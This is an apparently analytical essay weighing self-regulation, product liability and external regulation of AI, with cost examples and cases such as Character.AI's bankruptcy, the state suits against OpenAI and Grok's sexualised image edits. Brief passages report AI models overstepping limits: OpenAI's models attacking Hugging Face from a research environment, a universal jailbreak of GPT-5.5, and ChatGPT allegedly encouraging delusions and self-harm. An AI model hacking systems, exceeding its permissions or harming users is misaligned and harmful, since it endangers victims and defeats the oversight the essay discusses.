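A tax credit or a medal restricts companies much less than a requirement for approval in advance, because a product without one can still be sold. But someone outside the company has to award it, so a government that adopts these schemes no longer relies on product makers alone.

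### Premise 4: approval in advance delays products and protects incumbents

Sacks opposes requiring AI models to be approved in advance. In June 2026 he warned against "an FDA for AI" and said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. In August he called the idea "a DMV for AI", referring to the US state offices that license drivers and are known for their queues. Kahn quotes his prediction that models would wait in "long queues" for testing and approval, while China would not adopt the same constraints.

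The delay is real, but it may shorten the lead by less than Sacks implies. A three-month approval would equal a third to a half of a six-to-nine-month lead. However, a company can keep training its next model while the last one waits, so it would lose three months of sales and use, plus whatever it would have learned from users. The loss to research could be considerably smaller. If a rule also made companies stop training, Sacks's arithmetic would be much closer to right.

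Kahn also disputes the contrast with China, which already has stricter laws than the United States on data labelling and on identifying AI-generated content. Those laws show that China is willing to constrain its own AI companies in some ways, but they are only a partial answer to Sacks because they don't create an approval regime for frontier models.

Users lose out when a product is delayed, whatever China does, which is why Anthropic launched Fable 5 with broad filters instead of waiting for better ones. This year's students can benefit from a tutor that explains biology well, and a regulator that is blamed only for the products it allows has little reason to hurry.

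The other half of the premise is about competition. Sacks accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. Amodei had published an essay in June alongside Anthropic's legislative proposal on testing frontier models. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a Patriot Post column by Erick Erickson, develops the charge. Erickson says that Anthropic's Claude wrote it with only a few edits from him. The column's central argument is sound: audits are a fixed cost, which large companies can absorb more easily than startups. A $2 million audit would cost 0.003% of annual revenue for a company earning $65 billion, Anthropic's reported rate in August, but 20% for a startup earning $10 million.

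The column also cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline). But the board's job was to decide which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge, and that role lent itself to shutting out newcomers. An agency that tested only for safety would have less reason to exclude them, although its tests could still end up suited to the products of the companies it knew best.

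Legislators can shield small companies from the fixed cost of regulation. Amodei told critics that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models. The Patriot Post warns against an approval process tied to model size, but a size threshold would normally spare startups until they were big enough to compete at the frontier. They would still face a barrier at that stage, when new competition would matter most.

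Exemptions don't satisfy everyone. In July, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* described a dispute over a bill that, according to its defenders, imposed no restrictions on open models in practice and expensive requirements on closed ones. Opponents still asked what officials could do with the law if they ignored its spirit. A written exemption doesn't address that worry, which is about how much discretion officials would have.

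Kahn replies to Sacks that regulated industries can stay competitive. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, even if big chains find compliance easier. This is good evidence against the idea that all regulation eliminates competition, but weaker support for requiring approval in advance, because a restaurant may need a permit to open but doesn't submit each new dish for testing.

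Sacks's complaint about state laws doesn't support the premise either, although it concerns small companies too. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025) quotes him objecting to "50 different states running in 50 different directions". A single national rule would solve that problem, even a strict one.

### What follows if all four premises hold

If a product satisfies every premise, the argument shows that its maker should design the protections and that the government shouldn't delay its sale. This still leaves room for binding rules. Premise 4 is a reason to oppose one kind of regulation, and premise 2 is a reason to oppose statutes that go into technical detail. Requiring companies to publish test results or report incidents wouldn't delay any product's sale, and Sacks himself would accept some transparency and auditing.

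The maths tutor satisfies the premises about as well as any AI product could. Its mistakes in algebra happen inside the product, the tutoring firm can change its instructions the same day, and teachers will notice if it doesn't correct them. A government test before each update would delay improvements and add very little safety. If pupils also start confiding in the tutor, premise 3 holds less well, because the school pays for the product and may never see those conversations.

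Premises 1 and 2 fail for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't repair copies that other people already have. Premise 3 fails for models that can help with biological weapons or break into computers, since most of the victims would have no dealings with the company. Approval would delay those models too, but a delay of a few months is easier to justify when the harm might be irreversible. Market pressure may even push a voice-cloning service to weaken its safeguards, because some of its keenest customers could be fraudsters looking for the product with the fewest.

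## Whether the threat of lawsuits makes products safe

A voice-cloning service that earns money from fraudsters would have more reason to keep its safeguards if the fraudsters' victims could make it pay for their losses. Sacks relies on this threat when he prefers product liability to an approval process. Liability falls between built-in safeguards and external regulation because the state sets the penalty for harm and the company chooses how to avoid it, for example by adding a filter, checking customers' identities or dropping the feature.

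The main attraction of liability is that nobody in government has to know how to build a filter. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, by the economist Steven Shavell (1983), identifies four factors that determine when liability is enough: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm could pay for all of it, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Liability looks better where companies know more than regulators, and it usually looks cheaper to run. Regulation looks better where companies couldn't pay or would probably escape a suit.

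### A safeguard that costs $3 million

Suppose a product has a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm, and a $3 million safeguard would cut that chance to 5%. The expected harm, which is the chance of harm multiplied by its size, would fall from $10 million to $5 million. That $5 million reduction is more than the safeguard costs, so the safeguard is worth building. A company that had to pay for all the harm would save the same $5 million, so it would build the safeguard.

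No official needs these numbers beforehand, since a court only has to measure the harm if it happens. But a regulator who wrongly believed that the safeguard cut the chance only to 8% would estimate its benefit at $2 million and wouldn't require it.

Now suppose the company has only $40 million in assets. It can't lose more than it has, so the safeguard would cut its expected payments from $4 million to $2 million. It won't spend $3 million to save $2 million. A company that can pay in full won't build the safeguard either if victims sue only half the time, because it would save only $2.5 million.

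These calculations assume strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm even if it was careful. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts would accept the safeguard as reasonable care, building it eliminates the company's expected payment instead of halving it.

| Company | Expected payment without the safeguard | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence |
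|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full, victims always sue | $10 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| Has $40 million, victims always sue | $4 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| Can pay in full, victims sue half the time | $5 million | $2.5 million | $5 million |
| Has $40 million, victims sue half the time | $2 million | $1 million | $2 million |

The company builds the safeguard if it saves more than $3 million. In this example, negligence therefore fixes either problem when it occurs alone, but not when both occur together. Negligence also requires courts to know what a reasonable safeguard is, which the government did not need to know under strict liability. This is hard to judge for AI, because every classifier misses some harmful requests and people have not settled how many misses are too many.

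Courts could also double the damages against a company that escapes half its suits, which would restore the saving to $5 million. Doubling wouldn't help if the company can't pay the ordinary damages. Compulsory insurance might help, if the insurer charged less for products with the safeguard. The company with $40 million has little reason to buy full cover voluntarily, because a fair premium would be $10 million and its own expected loss is only $4 million.

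### When the company can't pay

Character.AI runs a platform where people talk to AI characters. Several families sued it, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant that had hired Character.AI's founders, agreed to settle suits from several families. Settlements can compensate families without years of trials and appeals. But they end a case before a court decides whether the product was defective, so other chatbot makers don't learn which safeguards would have been enough.

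Some evidence suggests that lawsuits change products. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after Adam Raine's parents sued it. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats that November, while families' suits were pending. Both changes came only after teenagers had died, and the lawsuits may not have been the only cause, because legislators and regulators were also pressing chatbot companies at the time.

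On October 12, 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US procedure that lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. Character.AI's *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) blames "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) names high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and attributed its failure to high development costs. Lawsuits were only part of the trouble, and perhaps a small part. But whatever the cause, a company that has run out of money can't pay damages to an injured user.

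Character.AI announced the results of its bankruptcy auction on December 2 in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney won a package that included a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to some of Character.AI's technology for $20 million. A company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the platform itself, including the brand, apps and AI models, for over $32 million. The bankruptcy court still has to approve both sales, at a hearing planned for December 7 and 8.

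The two bids total a little over $52 million, barely more than the lowest possible figure for the debt. Injured users normally rank behind secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy, so those whose claims are still open may receive little. In the earlier example, the $3 million safeguard would save a company worth $52 million only $2.6 million under strict liability, so the company wouldn't build it. It would build the safeguard under negligence, because the saving would be $5.2 million.

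According to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows. If the court agrees, the new owner could run much the same chatbot without paying for harm it caused under the previous owner. The new owner could still be sued over new harm, which gives it a reason to maintain the safeguards, and the sale excludes the accounts of users under 18.

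OpenAI is far larger than Character.AI and could pay damages in most individual cases. It is less certain that people harmed by its products will sue.

### When victims don't sue

Many people with a good claim never sue. They may not know that a chatbot contributed to the harm, or the loss may be too small to justify hiring a lawyer. A state's attorney general can still sue on behalf of the public.

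Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and the complaint cites Adam Raine's death, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Florida is seeking civil penalties and an order barring OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without parental consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

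Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14. They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. Texas sued OpenAI nine days later (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*).

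OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect. In the same statement, quoted in Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), it called for policies that cover the whole industry, "not just one company". The company also said that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten of its teenage users use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

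These figures are weak evidence against the allegations, because a teenager who talks to the chatbot for hours about suicide barely affects an average across millions of users. OpenAI's point about the rest of the industry is stronger, because an order against OpenAI would leave its competitors free to offer less protection. Meta faced the same problem in August, when it agreed to an $18 billion settlement and stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. Levy notes that Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures, which the settlement didn't require of them.

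The eight states sued under consumer protection laws, and a company can respond to a claim of deception either by making its product safer or by saying less about safety. The complaints cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research, which gives voluntary promises some legal force but may also lead companies to promise less. They also use OpenAI's own admissions about the Hugging Face attack, which may lead other developers to disclose less about their failures. Florida's negligence and strict liability counts avoid much of this problem because they concern the product and the company's conduct as well as its public statements.

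The states suing OpenAI seek court orders to change how ChatGPT works, and some want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Such orders would go beyond liability, because the judge would be choosing the safeguard as well as the penalty. That would be close to regulation, but it would apply to only one company and the judge would not have an agency's technical staff.

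The suits also complicate Shavell's comparison of running costs. In principle, liability is cheap because nobody has to litigate over products that do no harm, whereas SB 1119 requires audits of chatbots whether or not they hurt anyone. But Bernard and Hendrix count 13 complaints against OpenAI in two days, and courts in nine states may now consider many of the same claims in parallel. California has removed some of the duplication by combining many of the earlier private suits into one proceeding. Lawsuits are also slow compared with the release of new chatbots. The litigation against Meta by 42 attorneys general began in 2023, about three years before the settlement, and chatbot makers release several generations of models in that time.

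### What a claimant must prove in Europe

From December 9, 2026, the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will treat software, including AI systems, as a product, even when it isn't sold as part of a device. The rules apply to products that reach the market after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a claimant doesn't have to show that the company was careless. She must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused a kind of damage that the directive covers. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person may legitimately expect or that the law requires. This rule is less strict than the one in the $3 million example, because a company doesn't pay for harm from a product without a defect.

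Suppose the tutoring firm adds chemistry, and its AI tutor tells a pupil to mix two household cleaners. The gas injures her lungs. Medical records show the damage, which is easy to trace to the mixture. Proving that the tutor was defective may be harder if only the firm has a record of the conversation and the pupil can't examine the model or its filters.

The directive eases proof in several ways:

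- If the pupil presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence. If the firm fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.
- Once there is a proven defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
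- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the pupil needs to show only that a defect, a causal link or both are likely.

The firm can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The presumptions would probably help the pupil a great deal, but they might be less help to the parents of a teenager who died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot. Suicide usually has several causes, and a court may hesitate to call it the typical result of a bad answer. The presumption about mandatory rules could help the parents if the law required the chatbot to respond to threats of self-harm and it didn't, because they could then point to a specific failure.

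The directive also suits products that change after sale. A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably wasn't there when it released the product. That defence doesn't work if the defect comes from a faulty update or a missing security update while the manufacturer still controls the software, a point *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) stresses for small software firms. A developer that loosens a filter after launch can therefore be liable for the looser version. Developers may find more use for a defence that some countries allow, under which a manufacturer can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect. Developers of new models could argue this often, since they regularly discover unexpected behaviour after release.

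National parliaments have to turn the directive into law. On December 4, Januschewsky noted that the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

### What the directive leaves out

The directive provides compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that it doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as money that an AI agent spends by mistake. Someone tricked by a cloned voice into transferring her savings to a criminal therefore couldn't use the directive to recover the money from the voice-cloning service.

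The directive would also have been little use to Hugging Face, because it compensates natural persons and not companies. It covers products that have reached the market, whereas OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from a research environment. Other law may still apply, and California sued OpenAI over the break-in in November. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a wider European debate about who should be responsible for harm during testing.

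The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but later withdrew it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were divided in October 2026 over bringing such rules back. A Green member remarked that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes in a house. The comparison is fair for physical injuries, but the product directive already covers those, so the case for new rules is stronger for the harms that directive omits.

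Constantin writes that Europe reached the same conclusion about liability as Sacks did. This is only partly true, because the EU uses liability alongside its AI Act's binding safety rules.

### Diffuse, delayed and catastrophic harm

Liability works best when a product clearly injures one person, who finds out soon and can identify the maker. It works much less well when the harm is spread thinly across many people. If an AI shopping assistant misleads a million people into overpaying by $20 each, they lose $20 million in total, but hardly any of them would sue. A class action or a state suit can combine the claims if somebody notices the pattern. Some losses are also hard to value. The state suits against OpenAI mention harm to critical thinking, but it is difficult to put a price on a weaker habit of checking facts, or to say how much of it ChatGPT caused.

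Harm that appears late is also hard to sue over. A pupil who let the maths tutor do all her thinking might not discover the gap until university, when proving the cause would be almost impossible. Even for the injuries it covers, the EU directive generally ends a manufacturer's liability ten years after the product reaches the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. The manufacturer may not last that long. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy after its platform had been active for about four years.

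A victim may also be unable to identify the responsible product. A fraudulent email rarely shows which model wrote it. If the criminal used an open-weight model on a private computer, there may be no company with a record of the request.

Catastrophic harm is the hardest case because no company could pay for it. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a $200 million safeguard would remove the risk. The safeguard would prevent $1 billion in expected harm, but a developer with $100 billion in assets would save at most $100 million in expected payments. The threat of lawsuits alone therefore wouldn't persuade it to build the safeguard, even under a negligence rule. Damages also can't compensate people who have died, however rich the developer is.

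Shavell concluded that liability should mainly control the risk of typical accidents, while activities with serious hazards to health or the environment need direct constraints. The chemistry pupil's injury is an example of the first kind of risk, and a model that could help someone make a biological weapon poses the second. Many AI products pose both, which favours combining liability with regulation. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, argued that using both is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack knowledge about individual companies, and some companies can't pay damages or avoid being sued altogether. In the $3 million example, a rule could make the company with $40 million build the safeguard, and liability would still give richer companies a reason to do more than the rule required.

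## The argument for external regulation

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US telecommunications regulator from 2013 to 2017, disagrees with Sacks about who should decide what is safe enough. He argued in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in September 2026, that someone has to ensure that AI companies make decisions in the public interest. "Power does not regulate itself", he writes in *The empty national AI policy framework*, a critique of the Trump administration's plan for AI. He therefore thinks the real question is whether democratic institutions or the people who wield AI's power will write its rules. Google, Amazon and Meta donate to Brookings, but Wheeler's position would constrain all three, so the donations are a poor reason to distrust it.

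Wheeler's argument is about authority, and it would apply even to a company that made excellent decisions. Many supporters of regulation would add that companies have reasons to make bad ones. Their case needs four premises:

1. Some harm falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller, so the market doesn't price it.
2. A company that spends on safety alone can lose to rivals that don't.
3. Companies keep voluntary commitments unevenly and can withdraw them.
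4. Only law reaches companies that would not build safeguards.

If the premises hold, a public authority should set a safety floor, a minimum level of safety that every company must meet.

### Harm to people outside the sale

Suppose the voice-cloning service could demand proof that a speaker had agreed to the cloning. The check would prevent $10 million a year of fraud against people who have never heard of the service, but it would cost the service $2 million a year, mostly in lost customers. The service couldn't recover the money by raising prices, because its honest customers would get almost nothing from the check and its dishonest ones would leave.

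Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, made a similar point about the largest developers. He told NPR, in a comment quoted in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, that a race was driving unsafe decisions "whose costs are borne by the American people". He called for both legal liability and regulation.

Sacks would answer that liability alone can send the service the bill, but victims of fraud often can't tell which service the criminal used.

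A harder objection is that benefits reach outsiders too. A researcher who uses a model to develop a vaccine helps millions of people who never pay for the model. If Fable 5's broad biology filters delayed work like that, outsiders bore much of the loss, and a regulator that counted only harms would make such filters too strict. The premise therefore supports rules only where the harm to outsiders is large compared with the benefits the rule would block. A consent check on cloned voices easily meets that condition, while a ban on answering questions about viruses probably wouldn't.

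### The cost of being careful alone

A company that wants to be careful may be unable to do so if its competitors are not careful too. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes this collective action problem as central to AI risk.

Suppose two developers, A and B, each expect to earn $10 billion from a new model. Thorough testing costs $1 billion. If only one of them tests, the other releases first and takes $3 billion in sales from the one that tests. Each untested model also risks an accident that would damage trust in the whole industry, at an expected cost of $1 billion to each developer. The table shows each developer's expected earnings, in billions of dollars.

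| | B tests | B skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A 9, B 9 | A 5, B 12 |
| A skips the tests | A 12, B 5 | A 8, B 8 |

A and B each earn $3 billion more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does. Both therefore skip them and earn $8 billion each, although each would have earned $9 billion if both had tested. A rule that penalized skipping the tests by more than $3 billion would make testing the more profitable choice, and each company would end up earning $1 billion more. This could explain why the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for regulation of their own industry, though regulatory capture, of which they have been accused, would also explain it. The table also leaves out harm to everyone else, and counting that harm would strengthen the case for testing.

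The numbers are invented, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its safety policy for tracking abilities that could cause severe harm, makes some allowance for competition between developers. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) found that the policy gives the chief executive more room to release dangerous capabilities if other developers have done so. Duball also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about model security months before the Hugging Face attack, while executives called for faster testing. The emails behind that report are evidence of haste, but competition may not have caused it.

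Some companies have nonetheless slowed down alone. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its most capable model too dangerous for general release and confined it to a small group of cybersecurity partners. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026) cites this and similar cases as evidence that companies already govern themselves to a considerable degree. Anthropic may have expected to lose much less by waiting than the $3 billion in the table. A company with the strongest model loses less by waiting than one that is trying to catch up, so the example is weak evidence of how other companies would behave.

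Foreign competition is a more serious problem for the premise. If developer B is Chinese, an American penalty can apply to the products it sells in the United States but not to its research at home or its sales elsewhere. A national rule could therefore end the race between American companies without ending the race between countries. This doesn't matter much for chatbots, because the people a country wants to protect mostly use products on sale there. It matters a great deal for a model that could help someone attack a power grid from abroad, and only an agreement between governments would fully solve that problem.

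### What companies did with their promises

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including testing models before release, reporting their limitations, and protecting model weights (the trained parameters) from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 signatories' public disclosures against a detailed rubric for each commitment. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

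These scores measure disclosure, and companies have sensible reasons to keep quiet about their security, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. The 17% therefore probably understates how well companies guarded their models. But outsiders couldn't tell a discreet company from a careless one, which makes the promise hard to rely on.

Coggins and colleagues examined what a company's written policy obliges it to do. They sorted the provisions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework by strength, according to whether each one allows, encourages, requests, or demands an action. Only a demand binds the company. They also compared the framework's coverage with 24 risk categories from a repository compiled at MIT.

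Coggins and colleagues found no requirements in OpenAI's framework. It contains requests to evaluate three areas of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. They count 21 of the 24 risk categories as outside these areas, including fraud and unhealthy reliance on chatbots. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the chief executive appoints its members and can reject its advice or decide without it. A committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions.

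Part of this result follows from the method. Coggins and colleagues point out that the framework is materially just a PDF file, and by that standard no company policy could require anything. The narrow coverage is also partly deliberate, because OpenAI wrote the framework for catastrophic harm and describes it as one component of its safety work. The provisions on the chief executive are the most informative finding, since OpenAI could have written them differently. They also limit what a legislature gains by making such policies enforceable, as California did in SB 53, because OpenAI's framework allows the chief executive to overrule the safety group.

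In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the newest pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, at the White House. According to Duball, the companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into systems. The pledge also calls for outside assessments and for an independent committee of each company's board to review internal reports. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

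Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with bad actors. Duball points out that the list omits the Federal Trade Commission, which normally pursues companies for deceiving consumers.

Commentators' reactions to the pledge differed less than their politics would suggest. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Londono of the libertarian Cato Institute called it a positive step in many ways but thought it left questions about governing the most advanced models unanswered. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argued that the pledge would need binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), Wheeler objected that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their oversight. A company that can choose what its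 auditors examine could comply with the pledge and still hide its worst problem.

Gadinis gives the best defense of voluntary measures. Major developers now publish safety frameworks and release each model with a document on its limits and failures. Outsiders test some models before launch. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and published the result. These practices did not originate in law. Gadinis also says the EU copied the companies' existing system almost intact in its AI Act. If so, legislators who dismiss voluntary measures would be discarding their best starting point.

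That is a good reason to let companies experiment before a legislature acts, but it doesn't make the experiments reliable. OpenAI's promise of computing power for its safety team was also voluntary, and OpenAI broke it. Gadinis concedes that no independent party checks whether companies follow their own procedures, and he wants outside auditors to do so. The companies in his examples were also all willing to take some precautions.

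### Grok and the company that wouldn't

In late December 2025 the social network X let its users edit pictures by tagging Grok, a chatbot from X's owner, xAI. A stranger could reply to a woman's photo and tell Grok to put her in a bikini or transparent underwear. Grok then posted the altered picture publicly without her consent. Some of these pictures were of children.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The larger figure depends on how the group classed swimwear and other revealing clothes, but even a tenth of it would be 300,000 images. The people in the pictures fit the first premise because they had bought nothing from xAI and couldn't protect themselves by choosing another chatbot.

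| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2 | India's technology ministry gives X 72 hours to report what it has done |
| January 9 | X limits Grok's image generation in posts to paying subscribers |
| January 10 and 11 | Indonesia, then Malaysia, blocks access to Grok |
| January 12 | The British regulator Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| January 14 | California's attorney general opens an investigation; X announces that Grok's account will no longer edit real people into revealing clothing, for any user |
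| January 26 | The European Commission opens a formal investigation |

The first change did little for the victims, since anyone willing to pay could carry on. The second was a real safeguard, and it arrived 12 days after India's order. xAI could evidently have built it before launch, but fewer restrictions were part of what the company sold. It had been advertising a "spicy" mode for adult content since August 2025.

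xAI was under several pressures at once, including public anger and calls for Apple and Google to remove its apps, so the dates alone can't establish that governments caused the change. X's announcement is better evidence because it tied part of the safeguard to local law. X said that Grok would stop generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where such images are illegal.

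The safeguards were still incomplete. In early February, Reuters reported that Grok sometimes produced sexualised images of people even after it was told that the subjects hadn't consented.

An opponent of regulation could point out that India and Britain had laws on harmful content before the feature appeared, and xAI launched it anyway. The laws worked only after a great many people had been harmed. British law requires a service to assess the risk of illegal content before making a significant change, and Ofcom was investigating whether X had done so. The episode suggests that this kind of duty needs to be enforced at the time of release, because a fine months later can't remove the copies people have already made of a picture.

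The fourth premise is too strong because it says "only". Apple or Google could have forced a change as quickly as a government did by removing Grok from their app stores. But they can choose whether to act, while a regulator usually has a legal duty to enforce the rules and has to justify its inaction. Law also has limits, because someone running an open-weight image model on a home computer can remove the safeguard whatever the law requires of developers. A more defensible premise is that law is the most dependable way to make a company include a safeguard when it profits from leaving it out.

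### Skill and delay

Critics of regulation say that officials don't understand the technology. Trump made a similar point after the September meeting, telling reporters that it was hard for an outsider to get into such complex models. Tech Policy Press' *The White House wants to vet AI models* accepts this but draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that there is no real enforcement if the only people able to audit AI systems work for the companies. The federal testing centre, CAISI, relies on voluntary agreements with developers. The lack of expertise matters more for some rules than for others. Measuring whether a model would help someone make a weapon takes rare expertise, while officials needed little more than an X account to act against Grok.

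Rules can also arrive after the technology they describe has changed. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier report by the House's AI task force. Wheeler (2026) concedes much of this in *Governing the AI Transition*. He calls legislating during a technological change important but also risky, because lawmakers tend to define the future by what they already know.

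A law stays useful longer if it targets a harm instead of a technology. A ban on publishing sexual images of people without their consent applies whether the images were made with Grok, later software, or an ordinary photo editor. A law that set a minimum accuracy for today's classifiers might be useless in two years. Catastrophic risks are harder to handle this way, because a rule that applies only after the harm has happened is no use. Rules about warning signs have to specify particular abilities and tests, so they need an agency that can revise them.

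### When the industry helps write the rules

The third objection is that companies will shape the rules. In August 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to stop states from regulating AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). When states went ahead with chatbot bills, Google supported some of them.

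Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills introduced in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho in early 2026. All six closely resembled a law that Oregon had just passed, but differed in ways that helped companies. Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which could have excluded some of Google's and Meta's most popular products. The bills also restricted lawsuits, and the most restrictive allowed only the state's attorney general to enforce the law. The third change concerned age, and in Hawaii the extra duties towards children would apply only if a company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor, so a company with a strong suspicion might escape them.

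Google backed the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii in March. Any company may try to influence bills in this way. The shared wording suggests that someone coordinated the bills, though the wording alone doesn't show who. Google and the sponsoring lawmakers didn't answer Transformer's questions about its role. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said that it had seen no model bill but that Google had been consistent about what it wanted.

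The trade group criticised the age clause too, but for demanding too much. It argued that even Hawaii's wording could force companies to verify users' ages or collect excessive data about their behaviour. That would harm users' privacy, and a legislator could reasonably decide against a broader duty for that reason. The exemption for chatbots inside other services is much harder to defend on privacy grounds, because a child's conversation is no less risky when the chatbot is part of a social network.

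By September 2026, all six states except Arizona had passed laws on companion chatbots, judging by the list in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Those laws may differ from the early bills, because legislators were still amending the bills in March. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, which campaigned for an alternative in Hawaii, feared that weak laws would lead legislators to believe they had fixed the problem. This is the most damaging form of the objection, because a weak law could then delay a better one for years.

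Consumer groups can draft legislation too. More than 70 organisations endorsed the Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill*, a rival model law that treats chatbots as products and holds their makers responsible for the harm they cause. Industry influence is a good reason to watch exemptions closely, but a weak argument for leaving the matter to companies, because without any law they would write all the rules themselves. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, want civil society and the people affected by AI to have a formal place in the process.

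### An industry-run regulator

Some people propose accepting the industry's influence and supervising it. By September 2026 the White House was considering two versions of an industry-run body, according to *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026).

One approach would copy film ratings. The Motion Picture Association, the trade body of the big American studios, rates films by their suitability for children. No law requires a rating, but most cinemas expect one and enforce the age limits. The other approach would copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees US securities brokers. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and punishes violations, while a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

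| | Film-ratings form | FINRA form |
|---|---|---|
| Does a company have to take part? | No | Yes, in finance; in the main AI proposal, only after a voluntary start |
| Who pays? | The industry | The industry |
| Who supervises it? | No public authority | A federal agency |
| What follows from a bad result? | A poor label, which buyers may ignore | Required repairs or, in the end, a bar on release |

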